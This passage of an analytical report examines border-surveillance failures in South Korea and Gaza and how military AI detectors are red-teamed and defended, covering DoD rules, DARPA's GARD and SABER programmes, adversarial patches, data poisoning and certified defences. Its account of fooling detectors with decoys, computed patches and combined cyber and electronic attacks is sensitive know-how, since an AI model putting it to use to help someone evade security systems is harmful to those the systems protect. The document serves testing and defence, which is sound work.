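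Kim's *S. Korean military finds vulnerabilities in inter-Korean border surveillance system* reports that an official also offered another explanation, that the man may have balanced on one of the steel pillars, so the sensors registered no major shift in weight. If so, he spoofed the fence, deliberately or not, and tightening the screws will not stop another light, agile climber. However, BBC's *North Korea defectors* reports that an inspection found the fence pressed down, which should have set off a working sensor. South Korean media said the authorities had the man jump several times to check his story. Having him climb a section with tight screws would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

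The military had not inspected the system since completing it around 2015, although it had plenty of warning that the equipment was unreliable. Asia Economy counts 2,749 malfunctions and failures in the border surveillance equipment between September 2015 and August 2020, about one and a half a day. Repair crews who go only where equipment reports a fault won't find a sensor that has failed silently, so someone has to shake the fence regularly to check that the alarm sounds.

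The soldiers' response was also a problem. According to Yang's early report, *Deployment of Inspection Team Related to Vietnam on the Eastern Front*, soldiers had watched on a thermal camera as the man climbed, and investigators wanted to know why the troops still set out late. A search team found him 14 and a half hours after the crossing, 1.5 kilometres south of the fence, according to Asia Economy's *The Military Didn't Know About the Defection for 3 Hours*.

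#### February 2021: two alarms and no response

At 1:05 a.m. on 16 February 2021, a man in a diving suit came ashore after swimming for about six hours. Yang reports in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times* that four coastal cameras recorded him five times in the next 33 minutes and that the system sounded two alarms. The unit did not report the alarms to a higher office or send a quick-response team, although the rules required both, according to The Korea Times (2021).

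According to WRVO's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021), a soldier was adjusting the computerised surveillance system when an alarm sounded, and he ignored it because he took it for an error. Another soldier missed the second alarm because of a work-related phone call. The first soldier's response resembles the "cry wolf" problem, but he had a particular reason to expect errors while changing the settings. The published findings don't include the number of harmless alarms the two soldiers usually dealt with on a shift, which would show whether fatigue played a part.

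The man then went under the coastal fence through a drain 90 centimetres wide. After another border crossing through a drain in July 2020, the authorities had ordered units to check their drains by August. This unit could not have checked the drain he used, because it didn't know the drain existed. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times*, investigators found three drains missing from the unit's list, and the steel bars in one had badly deteriorated. An inspector who works from such a list will miss the same drains as the guards, so he needs to walk the whole fence.

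The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021) reports that cameras on another fence recorded the man three more times from 4:12, this time without an alarm. A guard noticed him on a checkpoint camera at 4:16, but the report took another 31 minutes to reach the main departments. Although he had used no disguise and cameras had recorded him ten times, soldiers didn't catch him until 7:27.

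#### January 2022: a search at the wrong minute

On 1 January 2022, a man climbed the fence in the other direction and returned to North Korea. The Defence Ministry believed he was the gymnast from 2020, according to the Associated Press (2022). Daum's *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times* gives the clearest timeline. Soldiers saw him near the border area at 12:51 p.m., broadcast a warning and did nothing more. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence, and this time the alarm sounded.

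Six soldiers went to the spot, checked the fence for damage and reported nothing abnormal, but a man who climbs over a fence may leave it undamaged. Three cameras had recorded him, so the unit could still have found him by replaying the footage. However, the storage server's clock was about four minutes wrong because soldiers had not synchronised the equipment twice a day as the guidelines required. Yang explains in *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea* that the unit watched the wrong part of the recording and saw an empty fence. Replaying ten minutes on either side of the alarm would have shown the crossing despite the clock error.

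The chief of the battalion's control room then closed the case without telling his superiors. A thermal camera detected the man again at 9:17 p.m., but the battalion commander assumed he was coming south. By 10:49 p.m., more than four hours after the alarm, the man was in North Korea.

The length of the division's sector made all of this more likely. Yang writes in *Three Reasons Why the Eastern Front Could Be Breached Again* that the division watched about 30 kilometres of land border and 70 kilometres of coast, while a division usually watches 25 to 40 kilometres in all.

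The Defence Ministry later announced a trial of an AI monitoring system in the 22nd Division's sector, as NK News' *South Korea to install AI system at border after security breach embarrassment* reports. Software that recognised people might have detected the swimmer on the three cameras that raised no alarm. It could also help guards by filtering out alarms with harmless causes. But the existing equipment had sounded alarms in 2021 and 2022, and a better detector would not have made a soldier report them.

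### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier along its 40-mile border with Gaza cost $1.1 billion and had radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. On the morning of 7 October 2023, the Palestinian armed group Hamas led an attack through the barrier. The Israeli army's inquiries found that about 5,500 attackers came through 114 breaches, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, as JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* reports. The attackers killed more than 1,160 people.

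In the weeks before the attack, Hamas openly practised at the fence with motorcycles, small bridges and explosives, according to a report by the Israeli broadcaster N12 that The Jerusalem Post summarises. A week before the attack, Hamas blew up a beam critical to the fence's structure, and the army reportedly did not respond.

Noa Melman, one of the soldiers who watched the border cameras, wrote three reports on unusual training close to the barrier, and other soldiers saw Hamas fighters rehearse attacks on mock tanks and border posts. Senior officers dismissed the training as a way to maintain skills and morale, according to Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*. The surveillance had worked, but the officers had come to regard such activity as routine.

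Hamas may or may not have intended this effect. It needed to practise anyway, and explosions at the fence risked alerting the Israelis. But a defender who gets used to harmless activity is equally vulnerable whether or not the attacker planned it.

PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* reports that the attackers knocked out surveillance cameras and quickly overwhelmed hundreds of soldiers along the border. The Christian Science Monitor adds that they used cheap drones against the high-tech equipment. Remote-controlled guns are particularly vulnerable to such attacks because the operator needs a picture of the target and a working connection to the gun, so destroying the camera or the connection stops the gun. If many cameras and guns share one communications hub, a single hit on the hub can disable them all, and testing each camera and gun separately would not reveal this weakness.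 Hamas had evidently thought about the hubs, because its attack plan, which Israel had obtained about a year earlier, included details of those near the border.

Shooting out cameras and blowing holes in a fence are uses of force that don't require fooling any sensor. The Israeli Defence Ministry says the barrier's sensors gave early warning. The ministry is defending its own project, but its claim is plausible because sensor readings from thousands of people would be hard to confuse with those from wind.

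The deception was aimed at commanders. According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the army's inquiries describe years of strategic deception, an operational deception before the attack and a tactical one the night before. In 2022, General Yaron Finkelman concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only by passing off its preparations as a drill or as a reaction to an Israeli threat. By 7 October 2023 he was in charge of the southern front, and at 3 a.m. that day he reportedly explained Hamas's heightened alert in those same two ways.

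Dismissing the camera operators' reports and the captured plan was an intelligence failure. The information was correct, and Hamas had not hidden it. Israeli planners had assumed a worst case of about 70 attackers at two places, and roughly 70 times as many came.

The barrier contributed to the disaster mainly because people trusted it. Zitun reports that confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops along the border. Yet an officer told N12 that the above-ground fence was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes. That delay helps only if enough troops can arrive in time.

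According to Ynet, a later review found the army's inquiry into the defence of the Gaza border thorough and reliable, but its inquiry into the night before the attack poorly conducted. The account of the tactical deception is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the defence relied too heavily on the barrier.

### Which link failed

Of these five cases, only the crossing of November 2020 clearly involved a broken sensor.

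| Case | What the equipment registered | What failed | Would a sensor test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igloo White | Many trucks, but none on roads without sensors | Coverage of the trail, and checks on what the bombs hit | No |
| South Korea, November 2020 | The man on a thermal camera, but nothing on the fence sensor | The fence sensor, then the dispatch of troops | Yes, but not the late dispatch |
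| South Korea, February 2021 | The man on camera ten times, with two alarms | The response to the alarms, and the unlisted drain | Only that some cameras raised no alarm |
| South Korea, January 2022 | The climb, with an alarm and film from three cameras | The search, the replay and the report to superiors | No |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Months of training and, according to the ministry, the attack itself | Commanders' expectations, the strength of the fence and the number of troops | No |

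The cases are a biased sample, because the public hears about a fence mainly when someone gets past it. The table omits intruders who turned back at an alarm, so it can't show how often sensor fences work. It does show that better sensors alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

### Exercises without warning

Testers can check how guards respond by sending someone to the fence without telling them, much as the Inspector General's testers do at airports. A unit that knows about an exercise will synchronise its clocks and keep its best people at the screens, so a scheduled test would have missed the faults that mattered in South Korea.

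Armed guards make this exercise dangerous, so a controller has to know where the tester is at all times and be able to call it off before an armed patrol meets him. The final approach and arrest can take place in a separate, announced exercise with unloaded weapons.

The most useful result is a list of when the tester touched the fence, when the alarm appeared, when someone looked at the picture, when the patrol left and when it arrived. For the swimmer in 2021, the list would show over three hours between the first camera recording and a guard noticing him. The testers should use their own clock, since the site's may be wrong, and compare the total time with the time an intruder needs to get out of the search area.

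To test for alarm fatigue, a red team can cause harmless alarms over several nights and then cross the fence. Another team should make the same crossing on a similar stretch where the guards have had only the usual alarms. If the guards take forty minutes to respond on the first stretch and five on the second, the repeated alarms probably caused the delay, though testers would need several such pairs to rule out chance.

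Few sites can hold enough of these exercises to measure precisely how often guards respond correctly. Even if the guards succeed in all twelve monthly exercises in a year, the results show only that their success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Supervisors can run more trials with less effort by playing recorded crossings on the guards' screens, but these test only whether the guards recognise an intruder, not whether the patrol finds him.

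If exercises are so frequent that most alarms caused by a person turn out to be tests, guards may assume that the next intruder is a tester too. They should therefore have to complete the full response every time and learn only afterwards that it was an exercise. Commanders also shouldn't punish guards for going out to a harmless alarm, or they will learn the same lesson as the radar operators.

An exercise with one climber reveals little about how a fence would perform in a mass attack. Langotsky, a former adviser on tunnel warfare, told N12 that he had proposed an exercise in which someone would play Hamas and work out how to breach the Gaza barrier. He didn't think the army ever held it. Although no army can rehearse with 5,000 attackers, it can switch off the cameras and the main communications link on an ordinary holiday morning and time how long its commanders take to find where the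 fence is open.

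## Testing military AI against a working adversary

An enemy who faces the same weapon week after week can study it, build decoys for it and improve the ones that fail. American rules already require tests against such an opponent. Yet in 2025 DARPA, the agency behind the game with the Marines, told prospective contractors that the Pentagon had no team able to run these tests on AI in the field. It has since started a programme called SABER to build that team.

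### What the American rules require

The main rule is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers weapons that select or engage targets with some independence. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that such a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." It also requires developers to design any AI in the weapon to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

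The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, spoofing and jamming. A gun that fires at a cloud of chaff has therefore failed, even if its radar and software worked as designed. Without this definition, a manufacturer could argue that the gun had met its specification. The directive also rules out a weapon that avoids hitting the wrong target by never firing.

The directive doesn't set a number of trials or a pass mark, and it doesn't mention red teams. It leaves the standards for operational tests to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. The phrase "realistic and practicable" also leaves room for judgement, so a test planner could decide that a cardboard box is unrealistic and leave it out.

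The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons, so it excludes a camera that looks for people at the edge of a base, even if the guards rely on it heavily. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring more of the detectors that people try to fool under the testing rules.

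Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. The officials have to check that the tests covered possible enemy action. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles, a description that fits the Phalanx gun, are exempt from this review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it in urgent cases. Weapons that skip the review must still be tested, but these officials don't check whether the testing was done properly.

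A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if the expected countermeasures are substantially different. This rule doesn't apply if the weapon stays the same and only the enemy changes. The armed service that owns the weapon must instead watch for changes that call for more testing, so whether an unmodified weapon is retested against a new decoy depends on this monitoring.

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI are vaguer. They call for testing of safety, security and robustness within a system's well-defined uses. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI contain nearly the same wording. Testing within defined uses is reasonable for software that sorts spare parts, but an opponent will try to create conditions outside a target detector's defined uses.

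### Pressure for speed in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of that update, described it as making "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" to the 2012 version.

A larger revision may be coming. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the 2023 text appears to remain the latest public version.

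The memorandum also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, and ordered a plan for an AI test range if money is available. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", after two White House officials review them, so outsiders may not see all of them.

The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This definition goes further than testing within defined uses, but it doesn't mention an opponent, so testers could satisfy it by testing a system in dust, rain and unfamiliar terrain. The 2023 directive is clearer because it names adversarial attacks and spoofing. Readers comparing it with its replacement may want to check whether those terms remain.

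In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that foreign adversaries might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, since these could lead the United States to lose access to bases abroad. He also questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. The letter doesn't cite a case of such manipulation, but the accident with USS Jarrett shows that a false target can make an automatic gun hit a friendly ship.

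A 28 September memorandum speeds up approvals for counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Pentagon bodies facing the same threat must use each other's existing test results, and they will give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Repeating an identical test usually wastes money, but a spring result is weak evidence about a decoy that first appears in autumn, so approvers should ask which decoys the earlier testers used.

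National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a single new task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. Tests stay realistic when the systems' users run them. But a task force under pressure to deploy quickly has a reason to prefer a red team that is easy to beat, so someone outside the task force should choose the red team.

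A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

### GARD and the photographs of printed patches

Before SABER, DARPA's main effort against deception was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme that began in 2019. Many earlier defences worked only against the attack they were built to stop. GARD's researchers looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and for better ways to test defences.

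Several tools for testing AI against deception are public. Armory runs attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, is a software library of attack and defence methods. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government, added APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. They generated the patches to make three well-known detectors report objects that weren't there, and photographed them from different distances and angles and in different light.

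The researchers found it very hard to keep the patches working in uncontrolled settings. Some patches still made a detector report the intended false object, occasionally even a detector they had not been computed for. Software could also be trained to flag the patches as suspicious.

DARPA ended GARD in 2024 and passed its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. A fixed set of photographs lets every team take the same test, as the British footage of sterile zones did. But the patches in the photographs can't change in response to a new defence. The photographs also can't show what a vehicle would do after a wrong answer, so testers have to put the patch in front of the vehicle to find out.

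### SABER's ground vehicles and drones

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) is a briefing for prospective contractors by SABER's manager, army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian. It describes plans for two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to stop a self-driving ground vehicle from crossing rough terrain to a goal. In the other, the team tries to make a drone fail on a reconnaissance or strike mission. The drone flies without direct human control because jamming may have cut the link to its pilot.

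| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser ranging, radar, a vegetation measure | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Light | Daylight and its own lamps | Whatever light there is |
| Movement | On the ground, along predictable paths | In any direction |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

The red team can guess where the ground vehicle will drive and prepare the spot, but it has to deal with many kinds of sensor. The drone has fewer sensors but may see a decoy from any side. When a prospective contractor asked whether fooling a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team must consider effects on several. This makes SABER more demanding than the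 clothing experiments, most of which used one ordinary camera.

The red team can combine four kinds of means:

- physical objects, such as decoys and camouflage
- adversarial AI, which exploits the way a network learns or classifies
- cyber attacks on the software and data
- electronic warfare, which interferes with signals

According to the briefing, no earlier work had combined all four. A combination can succeed even when each part would fail alone. For example, a team that learns from stolen files which detector a drone uses can choose a decoy to suit it. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian also said that researchers had concentrated too much on the trained model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the stored data and the links between them.

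The test counts only effects on the AI. Breaking into a camera to corrupt its pictures is allowed, because this makes the network misread the scene, but attacking the other side's command posts is not part of the test. This restriction helps DARPA learn what weaknesses the AI adds to the vehicle, but a good result won't show that the vehicle is hard to stop, since an enemy could still block it by digging a ditch.

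The system under test includes a human supervisor, and DARPA will count the supervisor's bad decisions as well as the machine's errors. It will also vary how conspicuous the attacks are. A crude decoy may fool the software but make the supervisor suspicious, as the stripes on Russian lorries might.

The programme was to last 24 months: four for preparation, nine for each exercise and two to write up the lessons. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems under the headline *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. The word "defend" is misleading, because SABER's focus is assessing weaknesses, not defence, according to DARPA's FAQ. On 4 May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

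Neither announcement includes results. Detailed results may never become public, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish.

### How SABER scores its red team

DARPA wants the red team to become more effective from one experiment to the next. The briefing defines effectiveness, R, as

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour without an attack and 12 under attack, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. The score rises as P, T or C falls.

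Combining them in one score can hide what an army most needs to know. Suppose that T and C run from 0 to 1 and that all three weights are equal:

| Hypothetical attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle by 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| Slows it by 40%, with faster and cheaper preparation | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.63 |
| Stops it completely, with the slowest and dearest preparation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

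Roughly halving an attack's time and cost raises its score by 40%, the increase DARPA wants by the last experiment of each exercise, even if the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The attack that stops the vehicle gets the worst score, although an enemy with a year to prepare and a large budget would choose it. Cheap attacks matter because more opponents can afford them, but a report on the exercise should give P, T and C separately.

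The formula also has a problem in the drone exercise, where the briefing lists the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. If the drone completes 80% of its missions undisturbed and 20% under attack, P should be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. With the failure rate as the numerator, P would be 0.8 / 0.8, or 1, and a more successful attack would lower the red team's score. DARPA presumably intends the success rate. The briefing also calls 1/R a stand-in for operational risk, but 1/R gets smaller as attacks improve, so a low value would mean a high risk.

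Average speed can also mislead testers, because a deceived vehicle might drive at full speed to the wrong place. Terrain affects speed too, and the developers plan to try the vehicle in increasingly difficult conditions. Unless it drives the same course with and without an attack, testers could mistake a slowdown caused by mud for an effect of the attack.

The programme's central hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques and tools does better than a team without them. But the briefing compares the team only with its own first attempt and mentions no second team. A better score after nine months could come from the new tools or from practice. To separate these effects, DARPA could give a second team the same time with the vehicle but only ordinary equipment.

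### Has anyone fooled military AI in the field?

DARPA's programme page *SABER* states that adversarial AI attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) attributes this to researchers having worked mostly in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

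The public evidence supports the statement if it refers to computed patterns, poisoned training data and stolen models, because there is no confirmed case of an army using any of these in the field.

The claim is harder to defend if it includes simple physical deception, and DARPA's briefing shows a decoy and camouflage being used against an infrared target-recognition system. Towed noisemakers drew acoustic torpedoes away from ships in 1943, although those torpedoes contained no trained network. DARPA's Squad X detector did contain one, and it missed all eight Marines. That test was a developers' game with a prototype, so it doesn't contradict the claim, but it shows that a trained detector can fail outdoors against people with no knowledge of machine learning.

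The evidence from Ukraine is inconclusive because there are no reliable figures on how often the dummies, stripes and tyres used there fool software, and not just human pilots.

DARPA was also looking for contractors for a new programme, which gave it a reason to stress what was missing. The briefing says that operational red-teaming of AI "does not exist". The web page refers instead to a limited ability, which is more plausible because DARPA had already tested a robot against Marines.

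Still, it is fair to call the risk unknown, and not necessarily small, because an army that had fooled an enemy's software would probably keep quiet about it.

### How much the red team may know

SABER will give its red team different amounts of inside information. DARPA's FAQ lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access without defining them. The last presumably means that the team can't even submit inputs and see the answers. With that reading, the levels compare as follows:

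| Access | What the red team has | What a success means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The network and its inner workings | A weakness exists, though outsiders might not find it | Good evidence of resistance to the methods tried |
| Grey-box | Some facts, such as the type of network | An enemy with decent intelligence could do it | Moderate evidence |
| Black-box | Only the answers to chosen inputs | An enemy able to try out a copy could do it | Moderate evidence |
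| Hidden-box | General knowledge of the system | Many opponents could do it | Little evidence, since the enemy may learn more |

A test result means little unless it is reported with the attacking team's level of access to the system. Suppose a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed, 18 against a hidden-box team and 8 against a white-box team. A manufacturer could truthfully quote 18, and a critic could truthfully quote 8. The difference of 10 kilometres an hour shows how much the vehicle's performance under attack depends on keeping its design secret. For a vehicle that will operate near the front, where the enemy can capture one, the lower figure is safer for planning.

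The order of the tests matters because a team can't forget what it has learned. If the same people start with white-box access and then play an uninformed opponent, they will do better in the second test than a real uninformed opponent would. Testers should start with the least information and add more, or use separate teams. DARPA plans to combine its contractors into a single red team, so the order could affect its results considerably.

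Test designers must also decide what the team may see during a run. A contractor asked DARPA whether the team could track the vehicle in real time and react to its behaviour. DARPA replied only that the team would learn from the assessments and that there would be no back-and-forth with the vehicle's developers. A team that sees each reaction immediately resembles an enemy with a drone overhead, while one that gets a summary in the evening is closer to an enemy who relies on spies.

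### Practice and changes between rounds

Each SABER exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. DARPA expects little or nothing from the red team in the first experiment, which mainly provides a baseline. The later experiments can show how quickly an opponent learns. If, for example, the vehicle averages 19 kilometres an hour against the team in month 1, 17 in month 3 and 9 in month 6, an army has roughly three to six months before a capable enemy learns to slow it sharply. The month 9 result would matter less to an army that replaces the software every six months.

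Practice can also mislead the red team. Suppose a vehicle gets stuck in one run out of five for ordinary reasons, and the team tries 40 useless tricks three times each. The chance that a given trick appears to work all three times is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does is

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁴⁰ ≈ 27%

The team may then present a trick that has no effect. Testers can avoid this by using practice runs only to choose tricks and measuring the chosen tricks in new runs, mixed with runs in which nobody interferes.

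Each SABER experiment will last at least seven days, which is long for a field test but too short to measure success rates precisely. If the drone can fly eight missions a day, a seven-day experiment allows 56. Dividing them among four levels of access, with and without an attack, leaves seven missions for each combination. Even if the drone completed all seven missions under attack at one level of access, DARPA could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate there was at least 65%. It may be better to test fewer levels of access in each experiment and fly more missions at each.

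How to interpret a result also depends on whether the developers may change the system between rounds. If they leave it alone, any increase in the red team's success comes from the team's own improvement. The result then applies to an enemy who keeps learning while the army's system stays the same, which is realistic for equipment that takes years to update. If the developers improve the system at the same time, the two sides' progress can cancel out. If a vehicle averages 12 kilometres an hour under attack in both month 3 and month 6, the tricks and the software may both have stayed the same or both have become much better.

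Making the system more robust is outside SABER's scope, but the software may still change, because DARPA will pass on what the red team learns and the vehicle's developers will be working on its speed. The developers should therefore keep an unchanged copy of the software from the first experiment. Running the newest attacks against both versions shows whether the changes helped. Running old and new attacks against the unchanged copy shows how much the red team has learned.

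## Repairing a weakness and testing again

When a red team gets someone past a detector, the developers can retrain the detector on the trick, make it resist computed patterns, have it look for movement instead of people, or add another kind of sensor. Each fix usually helps against the trick that prompted it. Buyers also need to know how well a fix works against the next trick, and how much it increases nuisance alarms, computing time or the equipment needed.

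### Adding the trick to the training data

The obvious repair for the robot that missed eight Marines is to film people under cardboard boxes, mark each box as a person and train the network further on that footage. The network then learns to give boxes high scores, so the same trick will probably fail. But a closed box looks the same with or without a Marine inside, so the detector may also raise an alarm at every parcel. A network that receives several frames at once could learn to react only to boxes that move.

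Retraining with pictures of the box lets the system detect that disguise, but it does little against someone who walks behind a mattress, which looks like neither a walker nor a box. The developers can add pictures of mattresses too, but the red team can then use a different object.

Computed patterns make it easier to measure how far retraining carries over to new tricks. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, retrained three programs that help a detector cope with patches, using a large new collection of patched pictures. They then tried two kinds of pattern that they had left out of the training. The scores are average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100:

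| Defence | AdvCloak, before retraining | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before retraining | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 71 | 34 | 64 |
| AD-YOLO | 18 | 22 | 8 | 38 |
| NAPGuard | 52 | 73 | 50 | 71 |

SAC improved greatly against AdvCloak, but AD-YOLO barely improved. Even the good results are weak evidence of how well these defenses would work against boxes and mattresses, because the new patterns were still computer-generated, much like those in the training data.

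Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained programs to recognise one patch at a time. Programs built on VGG16, an older image network, did best on the patch they were trained on, while those built on a vision transformer, a newer design, did best on other patches. A developer who chooses the version with the highest score on the known trick may therefore choose one that does worse on new tricks. Testers can guard against this by giving the developers only some of the red team's tricks and keeping the rest for the test.

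Collecting the extra pictures takes time, and it can go wrong without anyone noticing. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied pictures for training construction-site robots, which have to detect workers who kneel, squat or bend over. Only 84 of the 3,762 people in the finished collection were in such postures. An automatic quality check seems to have made these postures rarer by discarding people whose joints the software could not locate reliably. By four measures of posture, people in low postures passed the check only 26% to 66% as often as others. None of these measures is fully reliable, but all four show a lower pass rate for low postures.

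Suppose a team collects pictures of 3,800 people standing and 200 crawling, and the check keeps 80% of the standing people and 40% of the crawlers. That leaves 3,040 people standing and 80 crawling, so the share of crawlers falls from 5% to 2.6%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping a picture for training a person detector whenever the box drawn around the person is correct, even if the joint positions are doubtful.

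### Training against computed patterns

A fixed collection of patterns goes out of date when someone computes a new one. Adversarial training deals with this by computing new patterns throughout the training. It looks for the network that achieves

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- x is a training picture, and y is the correct answer for it.
- δ is the attacker's change to the picture, within a set limit.
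- f_θ is the detector, and θ stands for the numbers inside its network.
- L measures how wrong the detector's answer is, and E averages over the training pictures.

The inner part finds the worst pattern for the current network. The outer part adjusts the network to do better against that pattern, and the two steps alternate.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used this method against both patches and patterned clothing. A detector trained only on small patches had an average precision of just 1.6 against the clothing texture from Hu and colleagues. Enlarging the patches didn't solve the problem, perhaps because they then covered so much of the person that the network had little left to learn from. Li and colleagues instead combined small patches with a faint change to the whole picture, of at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. They also divided each patch into 64 squares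 and kept the half that affected the detector's errors most.

After this training, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 60 against the clothing texture and 56 against a camouflage design. Without the training, it scored less than 1 against either. These are strong results because the attacker in these tests had full access to the trained network. The trained detector scored 91 and 86 against two kinds of patch computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN.

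On ordinary photographs of pedestrians, the score fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an earlier form of adversarial training. The method also needs a starting network that has already gone through adversarial training, which is a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues found no such network for the YOLO detectors, which many of the clothing experiments targeted, so they didn't test those detectors. The protection also varies between detectors. DN-DETR, which has a different design, scored only 17 against the clothing texture after the same training.

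Nearly all of these tests were digital. Li and colleagues also ran the trained detector on four videos of people in real patterned clothes. They report that it detected the wearers in most frames but don't give a count.

### Filtering patterns out

Developers can also leave the detector as it is and clean each picture first. A filter looks for a region that resembles a patch and then blurs it, blacks it out or fills it in. Zheng and colleagues compared eleven defences, most of them filters, on eleven detectors. Without a defence, the detectors scored an average of 31. The best filter, NutNet, raised this to 77 and took about 71 milliseconds per picture. Another filter, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per picture, which could be too slow to stop an intruder.

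In photographs of real printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture, which would help an intruder go undetected. NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other filter, but NutNet was better at restoring the detection of people. Testers should therefore count how many people the system detects rather than how many patches the filter finds.

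The filters helped least against patches that look like natural images. NutNet added only 7 to 10 points against these patches, compared with 31 to 38 against more obviously artificial patterns, and SAC made practically no difference against the natural-looking ones. These patches are weaker attacks, though, since undefended detectors still scored 71 to 73 against them.

### A guarantee for small patches

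A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no patch up to a stated size can hide a particular object, whatever the patch's pattern. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains this guarantee by drawing 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. It blacks out each side of each line in turn and runs the detector on the other side. If the patch is small enough, at least one line will miss it, and blacking out the patch's side of that line will remove the whole patch. If the detector finds the object in what remains, the patch's pattern is irrelevant.

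The program checks the guarantee for a photograph by going through every position where the patch could be. It certifies an object only if, for every position, at least one picture without the patch still gives a good enough detection. The check doesn't depend on any known attack, so a better-designed pattern can't invalidate the result.

The guarantee covers few objects, though. Xiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could place one square patch, covering 1% of the picture, on the object. They could certify only 18% to 23% of the objects in one standard collection of photographs and 12% to 16% in a harder one. At the same settings, the detectors normally found 80% of the objects in the first collection and 60% in the second. Ordinary performance fell by only about one point, but the program has to run the detector on up to 120 extra pictures for every frame.

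A patch size stated as a share of the picture can also mislead a buyer. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a 1% patch measures 100 by 100. It could completely cover a distant person who appears 100 pixels tall and 40 wide, so no guarantee is possible for that person. The certified figures don't apply to clothing that covers the whole body, or to a cardboard box.

Other programs are only guaranteed to warn that a patch may have changed the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) points out that a program could meet this guarantee for every picture by always giving a warning. A buyer should therefore ask how often a program warns about harmless pictures.

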